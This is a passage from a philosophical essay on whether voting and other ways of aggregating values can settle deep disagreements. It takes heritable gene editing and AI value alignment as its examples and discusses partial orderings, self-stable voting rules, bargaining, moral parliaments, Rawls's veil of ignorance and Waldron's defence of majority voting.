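The difficulties with standing and measurement suggest a general argument that aggregation can't settle deep disagreements. Every method of aggregation depends on earlier choices about who counts, how to measure their views and how to combine them. These are choices about values, and people disagree about them. The legislature could put the choices to a vote, but that vote would need its own list of voters, ballot and rule, so the same disagreements would arise again. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first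 gained the vote when men voted for it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) makes a similar point about AI systems that learn values from human behaviour, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour they learn from.

The result generally depends on earlier choices, but not always. If everyone prefers the same policy, any sensible rule will select it. Even when people disagree, several rules may select the same policy, so a legislature could try them all and argue about the rules only if the results differ. It would still have to decide which rules to try, but that is an easier question. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) considers it plausible that different methods benefit different people and values, so the legislature should not count on the rules giving the same result for a contested technology.

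People may not always disagree about these choices. Citizens who argue bitterly about embryos mostly accept that each adult should have one vote. As Halpern and colleagues note, social choice theory makes the values built into each rule explicit, which could help people agree on a rule. But this doesn't work when they disagree about who counts. If embryos count as people, that almost settles whether researchers may destroy them, so neither side can accept the other's view of who counts without conceding most of the argument.

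Voting on the voting rule also need not lead to an endless series of votes, because a rule can survive a vote held under that same rule. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens want to decide by simple majority and 40 want to require a two-thirds majority. If the simple-majority rule is already in force, it survives by 60 votes to 40. If the two-thirds rule is in force, it also survives, because the 60 need 67 votes to replace it. The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson call such rules self-stable. Both rules are self-stable here, so the citizens keep whichever one they started with.

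So the argument shows that a collective answer rests on at least one choice that was not itself made by aggregating judgements. But the same is true of the alternatives. Baum points out that designers who ignore public opinion and give an AI system a fixed moral theory also have to decide whether future generations count. The legislature would face the same question if it left the moratorium to a panel of experts.

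### Acting only on shared rankings

One response is to act only where people already agree. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) proposes this standard for AI systems. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how to rank B and C. Mathematicians call a ranking with such gaps a partial ordering. Korinek and Balwit would bar AI systems from contradicting the partial ordering that society shares. They would also accept near-universal agreement, such as that saving lives is good, because requiring unanimity would leave more gaps.

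This could settle part of a deep disagreement. People who disagree about embryos can still agree that clinics should not use an editing technique that its own developers consider unready. Ana, Ben and Carla could similarly agree that a licence with a cheap, effective safeguard is better than the same licence without it.

But near-universal agreement can produce a cycle. Suppose ten equal groups rank ten policies. The first group ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts with policy 2 and puts policy 1 last, the third starts with policy 3 and puts policy 2 last, and so on. Then 90% prefer policy 1 to policy 2, 90% prefer policy 2 to policy 3, and so on, but 90% also prefer policy 10 to policy 1. With enough options, any majority requirement short of unanimity can allow a cycle like this.

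Korinek and Balwit acknowledge that a partial ordering provides no guidance where society truly disagrees. They suggest that people may then agree to let each other choose, or that any choice may be contentious and governments will have to resolve it. Letting the ten laboratories choose for themselves would allow the most optimistic one to expose everyone to the risk. If people can't agree on whether a ban is better than no new rules, the existing default stays in force, even if it leads to irreversible harm. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, so giving future people standing would probably leave more gaps in the ordering.

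### Bargains and moral parliaments

People who can't agree on values may still be able to make a deal, but the legal default determines which side has to offer something. Suppose Ben's supporters value a ban at 10 units and would lose 3 units in taxes if the state funded other research into cures. Carla's supporters value having the technology at 4 units and the other research at 6. If the technology is legal by default, Ben's side starts with 0 and Carla's with 4. Banning it and funding the research would give Ben's side 7 and Carla's 6, so both gain. If the law already bans the technology and everyone's values are the same, Ben's side starts with 10 and has no reason to pay for the research, so Carla's side gets nothing.

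To bargain, people also need something to offer or withhold. Future people have nothing, so they get only what living people demand for them. People with protected values may refuse payment, though the results from Israel and Palestine suggest that a symbolic concession could help. If the laboratories can go ahead during the negotiations, they gain by delaying a deal, and the people at risk may be harmed before there is one.

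In a moral parliament, delegates would bargain on behalf of moral views. Bostrom proposed the idea in 2009 for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true, and the delegates can trade votes across issues. A society could instead give each view delegates in proportion to its number of supporters, but that is a different task, because the number of people who support a view doesn't measure how likely it is to be true. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik's *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* similarly distinguishes moral aggregation, which deals with competing values and uncertainty, from social aggregation.

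Suppose delegates who count only living people hold 60 of 100 seats, and those who also count future people hold 40. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 could win every vote. Bostrom asks delegates to bargain as if an option with 40% of the votes had a 40% chance of passing, although the option with the most votes actually passes. The minority could then offer its votes for faster approval of low-risk medicines in return for a ban on the one technology that threatens extinction.

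When harm is irreversible, this seems more promising than ordinary bargaining, because a minority can concentrate its influence on the decision that matters most to it. But it works only if the majority cares less about that decision, and Carla's supporters may know patients waiting for this technology. Real politicians would know that the 40% chance was fictional. Drawing lots would make the chance real, but it would risk an outcome that most delegates consider disastrous. Somebody would also still have to decide which moral views get seats.

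### Accepting a procedure that may be wrong

Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection, even if they disagree about which morality is true. One method he considers is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should choose principles without knowing who they will be. The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but someone first has to decide who is behind it. In the earlier example, a person who might be any of the 8 billion living people expects to gain 0.5 units from the technology, while one who might be any of the 88 billion living and future people expects to lose about 0.4.

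In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people who disagree about justice still need to act together, and that majority voting respects them by giving each person's view equal weight. Those who lose can keep saying that the moratorium was a mistake and campaign to repeal it. The experiments on losers' consent suggest that people can come to trust a decision they still dislike. If a vote isn't meant to find the right answer, it matters less that its rule depends on a choice made without aggregating judgements.

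A fair procedure can still use expertise. In *Regulating Genome Editing*, Cavaliere, Devolder and Giubilini (2019) contrast an "elitist" approach, which derives people's preferences from theory, with one that relies on the attitudes the public expresses. They defend an "enlightened democracy" that combines the two. At the South African dialogue, two legal scholars called for a legislative process that does not presume an outcome. But the country's health research ethics council has said that neither the relevant law nor its own guidelines authorize heritable editing as therapy, so opponents already have the policy they want while the process continues.

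Waldron's argument is most convincing when the losers might win the next vote. People can reverse a moratorium at a later vote, but nobody would be left to correct a decision that led to extinction, so even someone who gives no weight to future people has a procedural reason for caution. The legislature might therefore require a larger majority to permit a technology that could cause extinction than to delay it. But this would give opponents' votes more weight than supporters' votes, which departs from the equality that Waldron values. Patients who die during a ban also lose their chance to vote again, although the survivors could end the ban if it proved to be a mistake. How much caution this reasoning justifies also depends on the probability of extinction, which Ana and Ben disagree about.

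People may not even agree on which harms are irreversible. In *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026), the bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that emerging ways of reversing edits weaken the traditional case against heritable gene editing. If these methods work, later generations might be able to remove a change they did not want. But the methods could not undo harm a child had already suffered from a bad edit, and no such method could help after an extinction.
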